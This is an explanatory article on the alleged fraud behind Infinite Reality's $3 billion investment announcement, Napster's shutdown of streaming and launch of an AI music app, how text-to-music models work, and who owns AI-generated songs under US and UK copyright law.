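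The company raised its valuation again in April, to $15.5 billion, when it announced the Touchcast purchase. Touchcast cost $500 million, which accounts for less than a sixth of the $3.25 billion increase. The fund that held the Landvault shares declined to use the new figure because it did not know when it could sell the shares.

### The loan and the tender offer

Cole allegedly began trying to turn his shares into cash in March 2025, when he unsuccessfully asked an American bank for a line of credit. In May a lender in Kansas gave him $1 million. The SEC says the collateral was nearly 45 million shares. Prosecutors describe it as "approximately $45 million" of shares, probably by mistake, since Beacon Heart took out the loan and owned 44.9 million shares. Beacon Heart had promised $350 million for those shares, so the loan was less than 0.3% of that price.

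The lender paid the $1 million into an account at Welch's firm. Welch had drafted the loan agreement, and the SEC alleges that he and Cole supported it with many of the forged documents they had used on Infinite Reality. On Cole's instructions, Welch sent $552,800 to Cole and $22,200 to a man named Barry Taylor. Another $200,000 went into cryptocurrency for "The indigenous Nations' Bank", which describes itself as a bank under the laws of the KiKiallus Nation, a self-described nomadic indigenous people. The SEC's breakdown does not account for the remaining $225,000. Cole repaid none of the loan. If the allegations are true, this loan was all the money the scheme brought in.

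On 15 May, two weeks after the loan, Cole signed a letter of intent for a tender offer to buy shares from Infinite Reality's existing holders. This mattered more to staff and early investors than the original investment, which would have gone to the company. The tender offer would have paid them directly for shares they could not sell on any exchange.

Infinite Reality's lawyers asked Cole for proof that he could pay. Prosecutors allege that he sent them a screenshot of an $11 billion balance in a nonexistent account at the American bank where he had failed to get credit. He also told a co-conspirator to correct the format of account numbers on forged statements so they would "match all the others". He kept offering explanations for the missing money throughout 2025.

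### When the company cancelled the shares

Napster Corp., as the company was called by then, held an online shareholder meeting on 20 November 2025. According to Forbes, about 700 of its roughly 1,500 shareholders attended. Acunto told them he believed the investor would not provide the money. In an email afterwards, the company called itself a "victim of misconduct" and said that it was helping law enforcement and that some shareholders would now own a larger percentage because of the cancelled shares. It no longer expected the tender offer to happen, because the same investor was behind it.

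Sure Ventures' *Unaudited Interim Report and Financial Statements* (2025), published that December, describes the offer as a "major liquidity event" that the firm had expected during the year. Forbes found that the offer was the fourth since 2022 that the company had promised shareholders and failed to deliver. If the first dates from 2022, Cole cannot be responsible for all four, because he met the company two years later.

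According to the indictment, however, the company did not rescind Cole's shares until March 2026. Sure Ventures' *Q4 2025 NAV Calculation and Portfolio Update* (2026) reports that Napster said in December 2025 that the shares *would be* removed from its list of shareholders. The company therefore seems to have announced the cancellation in November and completed it legally in March. Cole had signed contracts for the shares and pledged some to a lender, which might explain the delay, though the company has not given a reason.

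In the same update, Napster said it would also remove the "cash receivable" from its balance sheet. A receivable is money owed to a company, so by the end of 2025 Napster was recording the investment as unpaid. It is unclear when the company began doing so. If it did so from the start, its books contradicted its spokesperson's claim in March 2025 that the money was in its account.

Napster also told investors that its share price would be "materially unchanged". This is correct if one accepts the original valuation, because without the $3 billion and the 24.5 percent of shares it was meant to buy, the remaining shares are worth $9.25 billion, the same amount per share as before. But the $9.25 billion was calculated from the price Cole had agreed to pay, so when he dropped out, the company lost its main evidence for the share price as well as the money.

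The fund that held the Landvault shares reduced its valuation by 30 percent. That looks generous, as the last valuation before Cole's agreements was less than half of $12.25 billion. Another listed investor, Mindflair, made the same reduction, according to AJ Bell's *Mindflair loss mounts as Napster value written down, NAV declines*, but it held its stake through the same fund, so its valuation was not independent. Stock market investors were more sceptical. In March 2026 Sure Ventures' shares traded at 45p, 70 percent below the 152.9p that the company calculated they were worth. That discount applies to all its investments, so only part of it can be due to Napster.

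### How much management knew

The authorities treat the company as the victim. *North Carolina Man Charged With Scheme To Fraudently Obtain Hundreds Of Millions*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, quotes Ketty Larco-Ward of the US Postal Inspection Service, which worked on the case, calling the company "unsuspecting". Forbes reported in November 2025 that Napster was not a target of the Justice Department investigation. Napster spokesperson Gillian Sheldon told Forbes that the company had made certain statements about the fundraising "in good faith based on what we understood at the time".

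Good evidence supports this reading. Executives had logged in to what looked like a real bank and seen a balance, and a partner in a law firm had repeatedly confirmed that the money was there or on its way. The executives kept pressing Cole for payment, and their lawyers demanded proof. It would also have been strange for them to give a quarter of the company to a man they knew had no money, because doing so reduced every other shareholder's stake.

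Forbes reported that creditors had filed a string of lawsuits against Infinite Reality over unpaid bills, and that the SEC had gone to court to make the company comply with a subpoena. The subpoena case has since been dismissed. Forbes also reported that the company had exaggerated its partnerships with Google and Manchester City Football Club, and had advertised "top-tier" investors who had never invested in it directly. The SEC had been investigating the company since 2022 over an abandoned reverse merger, in which a private company goes public by combining with a listed one. That deal, with Newbury Street Acquisition Corp, would have valued Infinite Reality at $1.85 billion.

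Forbes also found that the company seemed to be struggling to raise cash to stay open, and that some of its brokers and advisers had been in trouble with regulators before. A company short of money had a strong reason to believe Cole, and announcing a $3 billion investment would have made its shares more attractive to new investors and to the owners of businesses it wanted to buy. This does not prove that anyone at Infinite Reality knew he was lying.

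The company also seems to have checked very little. Calling the Malaysian bank on its public number would probably have exposed the imitation site. The company could also have tried to withdraw a small sum, although Cole had prepared an excuse, saying the bank could not make the transfer to America. Prosecutors and the SEC do not mention the company trying either step. Cole's own documents should also have raised doubts, since one put his net worth at $800 million and another showed him with 49 billion euros in cash.

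The statement to Forbes in March 2025 is the hardest to defend. If executives believed the imitation site, they could honestly have said that the money was in an Infinite Reality account, but they had much less reason to call it "available". By then Cole's payments were months overdue, the promised transfer to an American bank had failed and the company had received none of the money. The claim of "actively leveraging" the money could have been true only if it meant using the announcement to make deals.

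If the allegations are accurate, Cole probably deceived the executives in late 2024. It is less certain that they still believed him the following spring, when they were buying companies with shares priced on his investment. Forbes noted that Napster could have committed securities fraud if it knew the money was not coming and benefited from misleading investors or the owners of companies it bought. No authority has accused the company or its executives of this in connection with Cole's investment.

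### The two cases

Cole is charged with wire fraud, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and conspiracy to commit securities fraud. The two wire fraud charges each carry up to 20 years in prison, and the securities fraud conspiracy charge carries up to five. Cole appeared in a North Carolina court on 11 June 2026, and the New York case went to Judge Vernon Broderick. Welch is not a defendant in the criminal case.

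In the civil case, the SEC wants Cole and his companies to give up whatever they gained, with interest, and both men to pay penalties. It also asks the court to bar Cole from taking part in share sales, except for trading listed securities for his own account. Taylor, The Indigenous Nations' Bank and its managing director, Derek Thiess, are "relief defendants", meaning the SEC does not accuse them of fraud but wants them to return their part of the loan.

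When it filed the case, the SEC (2026) said its investigation was ongoing. No plea, trial date or ruling in either case appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026.

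## Streaming ends and the AI app launches, January 2026

Napster shut down its streaming service six weeks after Acunto told shareholders that the promised billions were not coming. Side-Line's *Napster AI pivot* reports that the music stopped on or around 1 January 2026 while subscribers were listening, and that a page headed "Where are my playlists?" replaced the player.

"Napster is no longer a music streaming service," the company wrote on that page. It admitted that this could be frustrating for people who had spent years building playlists, VICE reported, and offered them a link to TuneMyMusic, which copies playlists between streaming services. The transfer includes only the list of songs, so anyone who wanted to hear the music again had to join a competitor. Subscribers had been paying $10.99 to $14.99 a month, according to the SoundGuys review of the service.

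Napster seems to have ended streaming without warning. American Songwriter traces the news to a Digital Music News report of 2 January, a day or so after streaming stopped. Hypebot's *Napster's Streaming Service Shutters as Company Rebrands Around AI* reports that subscribers complained on Reddit and elsewhere that their libraries had vanished, and that some said they were leaving for Apple Music or Spotify.

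Some users may have lost access to music before streaming ended. FreeYourMusic's *Transfer Your Playlists From Napster* (2025), a help page dated 30 September, mentions many users finding playlists or whole libraries missing. FreeYourMusic sells playlist transfers, so it had a reason to exaggerate the problem. But Napster had lost several licences that summer, and removing the music they covered would have left gaps in people's collections.

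Napster does not appear to have announced refunds either. App Pricing Lab's *Napster* lists what look like the old streaming plans on Apple's store, at $13.99 a month or $129.99 a year. Someone who paid for a year at the start of October would have lost nine months of music, worth about $97. Partial refunds for annual subscribers were the main request in Marlvel.ai's *Napster* (2026), an automated analysis of 100 app reviews from that May. This shows that some people felt cheated, but not how many were, or whether Apple and Google refunded any of them.

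Segal defended the change by comparing it to 1999, when the original Napster gave people single songs and the labels wanted to sell them whole albums. Now, he said, AI "is basically making all of us creators." That is a reason to open an AI music app, but it does not explain why Napster closed the streaming service overnight. The unpaid royalties are a more likely reason. With so many licences gone, every further month of streaming also risked more copyright claims. Side-Line wrote that the shutdown looked like "an emergency exit from a costly business", which fits what is known of the company's finances, though Napster has not confirmed it.

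### The launch

Napster closed its streaming service four weeks before the AI music app launched. Side-Line's account of what Napster offered in the meantime focuses on Napster View, which worked only on Macs and cost at least $20 a month.

The app came out on 28 January for iPhone, Android, Mac and web browsers. In its press release, Napster (2026) promised "no traditional record-label catalog, no rigid playlists" and listed four kinds of content:

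- AI-generated music in every genre, "uniquely composed for each listener"
- podcasts that AI characters write and host, and that change with audience feedback
- wellness audio, such as ambient music, sleep recordings and meditation soundtracks
- "AI artist collaboration", in which a user writes, produces and performs a song with an AI artist and can then publish it in the app

Napster called the last of these "first-of-its-kind". Users could also design their own AI artist. In a 2026 interview on Dailymotion, a Napster executive said these characters have careers in which they release music, host podcasts and collect followers.

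Some of the press release does not match the app that reviewers found. Segal said that every interaction with an AI artist would become "a unique performance", and Tom's Guide's *Napster is back*, a news article based on the release, said there would be no static playlists. Another writer at the site then opened the app, which could generate new music, and also found a catalogue of finished songs, sorted by genre, with titles and artists' names. He made two playlists from them and replayed his favourite song several times.

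Acunto said in the release that "the age of passive consumption is over." A figure from Suno, the best-known AI music service, offers some support for this. Its chief executive says that 90 percent of its users on any given day make something. But those users had chosen a service for making music, unlike Napster's existing customers, who had signed up to listen to it.

Napster released the new phone app as an update to the streaming app, so it kept the old app's listings in both app stores, along with its reviews and download count. The publisher listed on Apple's store remained Rhapsody International, which Sony is suing.

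### One song, step by step

Napster has disclosed only the outline of how the app works. It told Rolling Stone that the app had more than 15,000 AI characters, all running on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. It also said it would license "ethically trained" models from other companies to make the music (Rolling Stone India), but it does not appear to have named those models or their makers. Although Napster described the licensing as a future step, the app was already producing songs when reviewers tried it, so at least one music model must have been running. Google also makes music models, but there is no public evidence on whether Napster uses them.

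The 15,000 characters include therapists and business advisers as well as musicians. They probably don't each have a separate model. Developers usually build such a character by writing a description of its name, manner and expertise, which is sent to a shared language model with each of the user's messages, and adding a face and a voice. This also makes the language model easy to replace. Station, Napster's talking kiosk for shops and hotels, used OpenAI's models around the time the music app launched on Google's.

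TechRadar's *Napster's back* describes how its reviewer made a song called "Bristol Nights". He chose Nina Jenkins (@nyx), the hip-hop specialist, from a list of AI artists arranged by genre, then typed a request for something with a "Bristol, UK sound like Massive Attack."

The app then needed lyrics and a description of the sound. MWM's *Napster* reproduces a Napster screenshot that shows an AI artist beside the lyrics it has generated for a West Coast love story. Gemini presumably writes the lyrics, and probably also turns the conversation into a style description for the music model, with details such as genre, tempo, mood and voice. Napster has not confirmed either point.

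This step seems to have gone wrong, because the finished song's lyrics included "Massive Attack" and "Bristol", which the reviewer had mentioned to describe a sound. A person who knew the band would have used slow beats, heavy bass and half-whispered vocals, and written the lyrics about something else. The software did capture some of the style, since the reviewer found the results moody and downbeat, as he had asked. It may strip artists' names from style descriptions to avoid imitation, but that would not explain why the band's name appeared in the lyrics.

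The app produced the audio in a few seconds. "Bristol Nights" was 3 minutes and 7 seconds long, and the app made a few similar tracks as alternatives. It also included a video of Nina rapping, but her lips did not match the song, so the app probably made the video separately or reused a stock clip.

Revision is the least documented step. AppGoblin's *Napster*, a page on an app-tracking site, preserves the store description from the launch, in which Napster promised feedback on lyrics, sound and structure, and AI musicians that "remember your style and where you left off". Napster has not said how the app handles a request such as quieter drums. It might change the drums in the existing recording, or it might add "quiet drums" to the description and generate another song with a different melody.

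Napster says the finished tracks come mixed and mastered, with album art, and that users can share them or publish them in the app immediately.

### How a model turns text into sound

Digital audio is a list of numbers, each giving the position of the sound wave at one instant. A song as long as "Bristol Nights", sampled 48,000 times a second in stereo, has about 18 million numbers. Early neural networks generated audio one number at a time, which was very slow. Nearly all current models work on a compressed version of the sound and expand it at the end.

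Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans (2026) use MusicGen, a 2023 model for short clips, to explain the compression in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio*. MusicGen uses audio with 32,000 numbers a second. An encoder cuts each second into 50 slices and describes each slice with four codes, each picked from a table of 2,048 entries. The first code gives a rough version of the slice, and the other three correct the remaining errors. One second of music takes 200 codes, so "Bristol Nights" would need 37,400 codes instead of about 6 million numbers. A decoder, trained together with the encoder on real recordings, turns the codes back into sound.

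The generator is a separate model that produces new sequences of codes. It trains on recordings paired with text descriptions and learns which codes tend to follow which, and how this depends on the words. To make a song from a user's description, it predicts a likely first code, then predicts each later code from the description and the codes so far. Chatbots write sentences by the same method, called autoregression. Each choice is partly random, so the same description gives a different song every time.

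Diffusion is the main alternative. In training, the model learns to remove random noise that has been mixed into compressed recordings. To generate a song, it starts with pure noise the length of the whole song and cleans it up in repeated passes. The text description guides every pass, so the starting noise can become a country ballad or a techno track depending on the words.

Many recent systems use both methods, with a language model planning the song and a diffusion model producing the sound. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a freely available system of this type. It is useful here because Napster and Suno publish so little about their own systems. Given a vague request, ACE-Step's language model first writes out the tempo, key, length and structure, along with lyrics and a fuller description. It then produces a rough sketch of the music as a series of codes,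 five for each second, or 935 for a song of 3:07.

The diffusion model fills in the sketch. It works on a compressed form of the audio with 25 slices a second and 64 numbers per slice, or about 300,000 numbers for the same song. The developers trained a faster version that needs 8 passes instead of 50. It makes a four-minute song in about a second on a data-centre chip and in less than ten seconds on a good gaming PC. The few seconds that TechRadar's reviewer waited are therefore normal and give little evidence of which model Napster was using.

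Modrzejewski and colleagues point out a problem with splitting the work between two models. The second model usually trains on clean plans taken from real music, but then has to work from the first model's plans, which contain mistakes absent from its training data. Models also sing lyrics wrongly or make them up often enough that several research groups now train models specifically to avoid this.

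ACE-Step can also revise part of a song, which its developers call repainting. The user marks a section, such as the second verse, and the model leaves the rest unchanged. It replaces the marked section with noise, then removes the noise to produce a new verse that fits the music on either side. It can also keep a song's melody while changing the voice and instruments. In blind comparisons, listeners ranked its songs between those of two recent Suno models, v4.5 and v5.

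A company launching a music app in early 2026 did not need to develop its own music model, because it could download one with good sound and proper editing for free. There is no sign that Napster used this model. But if its app could not change a song's drums without replacing the song, the reason was not a lack of available technology.

### Conversation or prompt

Rolling Stone described the Napster app as a layer of chatbot personality on top of music generation already familiar to Suno's users. The two services use similar underlying technology. In Sequoia Capital's *Suno's Mikey Shulman*, Suno's chief executive explains that when someone types a request for an upbeat 1990s hip-hop track about a road trip, language models write the lyrics and expand "'90s hip hop" into more detailed style cues. The music model then turns both into sound.

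Shulman says Suno chose autoregression over diffusion because it wanted whole songs that told a story, even though competitors' short clips sounded crisper. That was a real trade-off at the time, but diffusion models can now make full songs too.

Suno and Napster differ mainly in what happens before the music model starts. Shulman concedes that the first attempt at the road-trip song will probably be wrong because the user has given so little information, and says that users can then try again. A chatbot could first ask who was on the trip, what happened, and whether the song should be funny, then remember the answers for the next song. People who know what they like but not how to describe it might get much further this way than with an empty text box. This seems to me the best argument for Napster's design.

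However, users can change a song through conversation only in ways the music model supports. Suno's paid subscribers can work on the sound directly by splitting a song into separate vocal and instrument tracks, adding new vocals to an existing song and recording their own voice, according to Suno's *Start making music for free*. Napster's launch description mentions no equivalent tools. If the music model accepts only lyrics and a style description, a user who discusses the bass line with an AI artist still gets a new song, and its bass may not be better.

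Segal told Rolling Stone that he wanted people to create over many turns, "in the same way that humans jam and create stuff together." The comparison is loose, because musicians who jam play at the same time and react to each other within a beat or so. Researchers build models that can accompany a live player, which must respond fast enough for the player to act on what they hear. Going by its reviews and store descriptions, using the Napster app is more like working with a hired songwriter, because the user explains what they want, waits and listens to the result.

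When Rolling Stone asked Acunto why AI characters were the right approach, he said, "It's not the way, it's a way." He described the approach as "putting a face to your creativity" and compared the characters to apps that alter a singer's voice, except that someone else now delivers the user's ideas. This claim is more modest and easier to defend than the press release's claim of a new era of music, and it allows for people who would rather type.

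At launch, Napster advertised "no typing prompts into a box", although TechRadar's reviewer typed his request. By version 11.0.0, later in 2026, Napster was promoting text chat as a new feature, and users could ask any of its AI music producers for a track during an ordinary conversation.

### What the reviewers found

Of the three reviewers discussed here, only TechRadar's made a song. He found the process easy and thought the video characters made it feel more collaborative, but he had little control over the sound once he had chosen an artist and typed his request. He found the songs pleasant enough but "a bit soulless and bland, a little too perfect", a complaint he has about most AI music. He doesn't describe asking Nina for changes, so his review is fair evidence of what a casual user gets from one request but weak evidence about the long back-and-forth Segal had in mind.

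Elton Jones, who wrote Tom's Guide's *I tried the new Napster app and built an AI-artist playlist*, only listened to music. He went through every track in hip-hop, pop, metal, R&B and several other genres, and chose eight "Bangers" and eight "Duds". He liked "Midnight Serenade", which reminded him of 1980s R&B, and quickly skipped "Summer Breeze", which sounded to him like any dance track in a Las Vegas club. One of his "Bangers" was "Atlanta Sunrise" by Nyx, who also made the bland "Bristol Nights". Napster may have picked the best of many attempts for its launch catalogue, or the two reviewers may have different tastes.

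Jones called the app "a fun toy". He could imagine beginners experimenting with it but did not expect experienced musicians to take it seriously. He never tried to make anything with it, so he based the second judgement on how the songs sounded and could not have known how much control the app gives.

FOSS Force's *The Wild‑West Napster Is Gone. What's Left Is an AI Mall* is mostly about the other characters. Its author browsed the website and found an apparently endless scroll of them, including an "empathic therapist", a business adviser and a "family medical expert" dressed like a doctor. He guessed that the music feature could produce a song in the style of mid-1960s Bob Dylan, but did not try it.

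He recorded that users had to tick two boxes before talking to a character, one confirming they were 18 or older and another accepting that the companions "are not real humans". Neither TechRadar nor Tom's Guide mentions these boxes, so it is unclear whether they also appeared before a session with an AI artist on a phone.

The age limit did not match the app store ratings. In March 2026, the app was rated 4+, Apple's category for all ages, in Apple's store and Teen in Google's, according to App Pricing Lab's records. A parent who relied on those ratings could have let a child install an app meant for adults, and the only barrier was a tick box. Napster stated in a later App Store description that the app is for people aged 18 and over.

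### Prices, downloads and ratings

The app is free to download. By May 2026 Apple's store listed a Pro plan at $19, presumably per month, and packs of 100 credits at $1.99. Users spend credits to make songs and talk to the characters, and the later version gave new users 100 credits. Napster does not seem to have published how many credits a song uses, so its prices are hard to compare with Suno's. Suno's free plan covers ten songs a day, and its Pro plan costs $8 a month, billed yearly, for up to 500 songs, or less than two cents each.

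In early 2026, AppGoblin estimated that the app was getting about 450 new installs a month on Apple devices and about 1,000 on Android, where it had an estimated 4,900 monthly users. The site's all-time figures, 771,100 installs on Apple devices since 2012 and 21.5 million on Android since 2010, can't be used to judge the launch because they include the streaming years. Outside estimates for small apps can be far off, but even if the true numbers were ten times higher, the app would be tiny compared with the streaming service, which had five million users in December 2020.

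AppGoblin also estimated the Android app's revenue at less than $10,000 a month. Yet in March 2026 the app ranked 49th among the top-earning music apps on Google's store, and the iPhone version ranked 71st on Apple's. Either the estimate is too low, or music apps that far down the charts earn very little. Some of the revenue might have come from old streaming subscriptions that were still renewing. Apple's store still listed the old plans in May, and Marlvel.ai's analysis mentions complaints about subscriptions that persisted, but no direct evidence shows how much they brought in.

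The star ratings also mix two different products. The app had 4.4 stars from 15,400 ratings on Apple's store, but reviewers on the page complain about the search function and about scrolling through a playlist of 3,000 songs. The app no longer has their songs or playlists. At about six new ratings a week, opinions of the AI app would take years to change the average much.

On Android, App Pricing Lab recorded 3.2 stars and AppGoblin 3.68, both from about 165,400 ratings. Google gives recent ratings more weight in the score it displays, so the lower number may reflect anger about the shutdown. This is consistent with Marlvel.ai's reviews, in which the most common complaint was the loss of the music catalogue and playlists, and the most common praise was for the song-making tools.

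## Who owns the songs, and what the music models learned from

At the launch, Acunto promised that people would own the songs they made with the Napster app. "When you create the music yourself, you actually own what you created," he said in the interview published by Rolling Stone India. In the 2026 interview on Dailymotion, a Napster executive said that anyone who creates an AI artist owns the character and its music, and gets "100% of the revenues".

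Someone who only asks a chatbot for a song gets no US copyright in it, and the company's 2025 terms do not give users ownership of what they generate.

### The company's terms

Touchcast's *Company Terms of Service* (2025) covers Touchcast, Napster Corp. and all their apps and services. It is dated 15 May 2025, eight months before the Napster app came out. The app's page in Apple's store links to terms on Napster's website, which may be more generous. The May 2025 terms are therefore good evidence of how the company approached ownership before the launch, but not of exactly what app users agree to now.

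The company claims that it or its licensors exclusively own the sounds, characters, videos and other content on its services. Read literally, that includes a song a user has just made with an AI artist. But US users also have to license their outputs to the company, which would be pointless if it already owned them. A lawyer could argue from this that users keep some rights, though no clause specifies which.

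The licence lasts forever, applies worldwide, costs the company nothing and cannot be withdrawn. The company may copy, change, perform and distribute a US user's outputs and let others do the same. It takes a similar licence over material that users supply, such as lyrics, but only to provide, maintain and improve its services. That could include training an AI model on the lyrics, although the terms do not mention training. The licence over outputs has no such limit, so the company could sell a US user's song to an advertiser. Nothing in the terms entitles users to a share of revenue.

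Users could still license their songs to others, because the company's licence is non-exclusive. But they would have trouble selling exclusive rights, since the company could keep using the song after the sale. The company can also delete outputs at any time, so a user whose only copy is in the app could lose it.

Users' right to sell their songs elsewhere seems to depend on which plan they pay for. Gizmodo's download page for the app, dated April 2026, describes a Pro plan with up to 120 songs a month and "personal use rights", and a Studio plan with up to 300 songs and "commercial use rights". It mentions no music rights for free users. People who owned their songs would not need a particular subscription to sell them, so these plans look more like licences from Napster.

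Napster's competitors have become more careful about promising ownership. According to Dynamoi's *Do I Own AI Music?*, Suno told paying subscribers "you own the songs" until November 2025. The next month it began offering them commercial use rights instead and said they "generally are not considered the owner". Dynamoi attributes the change to copyright law, though Suno's new licensing deal with Warner may also have contributed. Luminate's *Who Owns the Rights to AI Derivatives From Licensing Deals?* notes that Udio, another AI music service, goes further and claims the outputs for itself or its licensors.

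### What the company may do with conversations

Acunto also told Rolling Stone that Napster was building a platform where customers would own their data, and said that people who type into ChatGPT do not own theirs.

Touchcast's *Company Privacy Policy* (2025), which also covers Napster Corp. and has the same date as the terms, gives the company fairly ordinary rights to use personal data for marketing and share some of it with advertising partners. The company may also remove identifying details from data and use the rest for research or other business purposes. The policy has no separate category for conversations with Companions, although people might tell a chatbot therapist much more than they would tell a shop.

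The Dailymotion interviewer asked what would happen to those conversations if someone bought Napster. The executive replied that customers should own their data, and that this "preserves humanity". The policy, however, allows the company to disclose personal data in a merger, sale or dissolution, one of which could easily happen given Napster's finances.

Napster declares in Apple's App Store that it may collect content from users but does not link it to their identity. On the same page, it advertises experts who remember each user, including a money guide that remembers "the bill you asked about". The app could hardly do this without linking conversations to accounts. Either the declaration is wrong or Napster interprets Apple's category narrowly.

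### Why a contract cannot create a copyright

Better terms alone would not make Acunto's promise true, because a contract binds only the people who agree to it, while a copyright comes from legislation and can be enforced against anyone.

Suppose Ana makes a song with the Napster app, under terms that name her as its owner. Ben, who has never used Napster, copies the song and uploads it to Spotify. Ana needs a copyright to sue him, because he never agreed to those terms. Napster can transfer a copyright to her only if it has one, and no copyright exists if the law recognizes no author of the song.

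If Ben were a Napster user, the company could hold him to its May 2025 terms, which restrict how users may exploit content on the service. Ana probably could not, because the terms exclude "third party beneficiaries".

Ana can still sell the song without a copyright, just as publishers sell Shakespeare's plays. But she can't stop Ben from selling it too, and a label or film studio has little reason to pay her for something it could copy for free.

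### The human authorship rule

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist from Missouri, tried to register the copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture made by his AI system. The US Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author, and in 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The Copyright Act does not define "author", but Reuters' *US Supreme Court declines to hear dispute over copyrights for AI-generated material* (2026) quotes the argument that several of the Act's provisions show the word means a human. For example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, which makes no sense for a machine.

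On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal. Mayer Brown explains in *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) that this leaves the 2025 ruling in force but does not mean the justices agreed with it. The ruling still stood in June, when Greenberg and Ganir reviewed the case in *Can AI Author Copyrightable Work?* (2026).

Thaler had acknowledged that the AI made the picture without traditional human authorship, according to Reed Smith's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The courts therefore did not have to decide how much a person must contribute for a work to be copyrighted, which is the question that matters for someone who spends an hour discussing a song with a chatbot.

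In January 2025, the U.S. Copyright Office published a report on which AI-made works can have copyright. To qualify, a work must have enough expressive elements determined by a person (U.S. Copyright Office, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). The Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" (quoted in IPWatchdog, *Part Two*, 2025).

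To show why, the Office used an image generated from a prompt for a cat with glasses and a pipe, among other details. The image matched some of the instructions but not others, such as a request for highly detailed wood. The generator also filled in what the prompt left open, including the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added an incongruous human hand, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. A request for a song leaves at least as much open, since someone who asks for a sad country song about a road trip hasn't chosen any notes of the melody.

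The Copyright Office has rejected an argument similar to one Napster could make, that users contribute more when they ask an AI artist for changes over many turns. Bounding Into Comics' *US Copyright Office Declares Generative AI Can’t Be Protected By Copyright* reports the Office's view that "repeatedly revising prompts does not change this analysis", and that effort alone does not earn a copyright. Even if a user shows taste and patience by rejecting nine versions of a song, the model still determines the notes in the tenth.

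I think the Office is right about apps that generate a new song after each request. Its argument is weaker for an app that changes exactly the notes a user asks it to change, since the user would be controlling the melody. The Office limited its conclusion to current technology, and courts don't have to agree with it.

### Three users

Ana only chats with the AI artist, so she probably has no copyright in the melody, the lyrics or the recording, however long the conversation lasted. She would own the copyright in a story or poem she had typed into the chat, but not in a short phrase. TechRadar's reviewer was in the same position when he made "Bristol Nights". The lyrics repeated two names from his request, but names can't be copyrighted.

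Carla writes the lyrics herself and has the app set them to music. She owns the copyright in her words, because the Office protects human work that remains perceptible in the output. If Gemini rewrites half of them, her copyright covers only the words of hers that remain. Ben cannot copy the finished recording without also copying Carla's lyrics, so in practice she has some control over the whole song. But he could strip out the vocals with ordinary audio software and use the backing track, or write new words to the tune.

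David generates several songs, cuts them up, rearranges the pieces and records his own guitar over the result. He owns his guitar part. He can also have a copyright in the way he selected, arranged and changed the pieces, if that was creative enough, as Barry Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025) explains. That copyright does not cover the AI-made pieces, so Ben could copy an unaltered chorus that did not include the guitar. The Copyright Office applies the same reasoning to films. The TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office* quotes an example in which a film with AI-generated special effects has copyright even if the effects do not.

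Acunto's promise therefore comes closest to being true for Carla and David, but Napster designed its app mainly for people like Ana. David would probably have to edit in other software, and it is unclear whether Carla could supply complete lyrics and have the app use them unchanged.

British law may give songs like Ana's more protection. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, computer-generated music with no human author has copyright for 50 years. The copyright belongs to the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for creating the music, which could mean Ana or the company behind the app. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games*, a 2006 case about a pool video game, the High Court held that the player was not the author of the images on screen, which suggests that Ana might not own the copyright in her song. Even then, a contract could transfer the company's copyright to her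 and make Acunto's promise true in Britain. The government has consulted on abolishing this rule, so it may not last.

### What "ethically trained" could mean

Napster's second promise was about the recordings used to train its music models. Rolling Stone India reported that the company said it would license "ethically trained" models from others. MusicRadar's *We don’t think that the future of music involves the labels anymore* attributes this promise to Segal, though it incorrectly identifies him as the chief executive.

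Acunto had taken a similar position six days before the launch. Bill Ready, the head of Pinterest, had written that the "Napster phase" of AI needed to end. In *I'm the Napster CEO and I agree with Pinterest*, Acunto (2026) agreed and criticised AI companies for scraping creative work without much thought for the people who made it. He wrote that Napster was "building the part where creators get paid from the start".

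He was writing about Companions, whose creators would own them and earn money when people used them. He did not discuss paying the musicians whose recordings had trained the app's music models. He also praised streaming as an economy in which services pay and artists get royalties, without mentioning Sony's lawsuit against his company.

"Ethically trained" has no agreed legal meaning. It most naturally means that the model's developer had permission to use every recording, which it could get through licences. The AI audio company ElevenLabs offers an example of how to make such a claim more specific. It launched its music model in August 2025 after making deals with Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, and the publisher Kobalt, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals*.

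A developer may need one deal for recordings and another for compositions. ETCentric's *ElevenLabs Debuts Eleven Music with Kobalt, Merlin Backing* reports that Kobalt said its artists had to opt in before it licensed their music for AI. Outsiders can ask the named partners about the deals, but the deals alone do not prove that the developer used no other music.

A developer could also train on recordings it owns. SOUNDRAW, which makes background music, says on its help page *Music Licensing & Legal Use* that it uses only music from its own producers. This avoids negotiating with labels, but outsiders have to trust the company's description of its collection.

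A music recording is in the public domain, and free for anyone to use, once the copyrights on both the composition and the recording have expired. Beethoven's symphonies are in the public domain, but a 2010 recording of one is not. In the US, only recordings published before 1926 had lost their copyright by 2026. A model trained only on those recordings would have trouble producing later genres such as hip-hop.

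Some companies might use the phrase more loosely. A developer could train on recordings without permission and pay for licences later, or consider its training ethical because it believes the law allows it. Whether a developer pays before or after training matters to competitors that licensed their data from the start. According to WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, such companies were disappointed when labels were discussing settlements with Suno and Udio in 2025.

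### Certification and the missing supplier

The best-known outside check is Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in January 2024 by Ed Newton-Rex, who had resigned from Stability AI over its use of copyrighted work. It certifies models whose training data is licensed, owned by the developer, in the public domain or available under an open licence that permits the use. A developer that relies on fair use for its training data does not qualify.

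Applicants explain in writing where their data came from and what rights they have to it. They must also have a reliable way to check those rights, and they must keep records of what they used for training. The certificate relies heavily on what the developer discloses, so a dishonest applicant might get through. It is still much better evidence than the word "ethically" in an interview, because the developer must make specific claims to an outsider.

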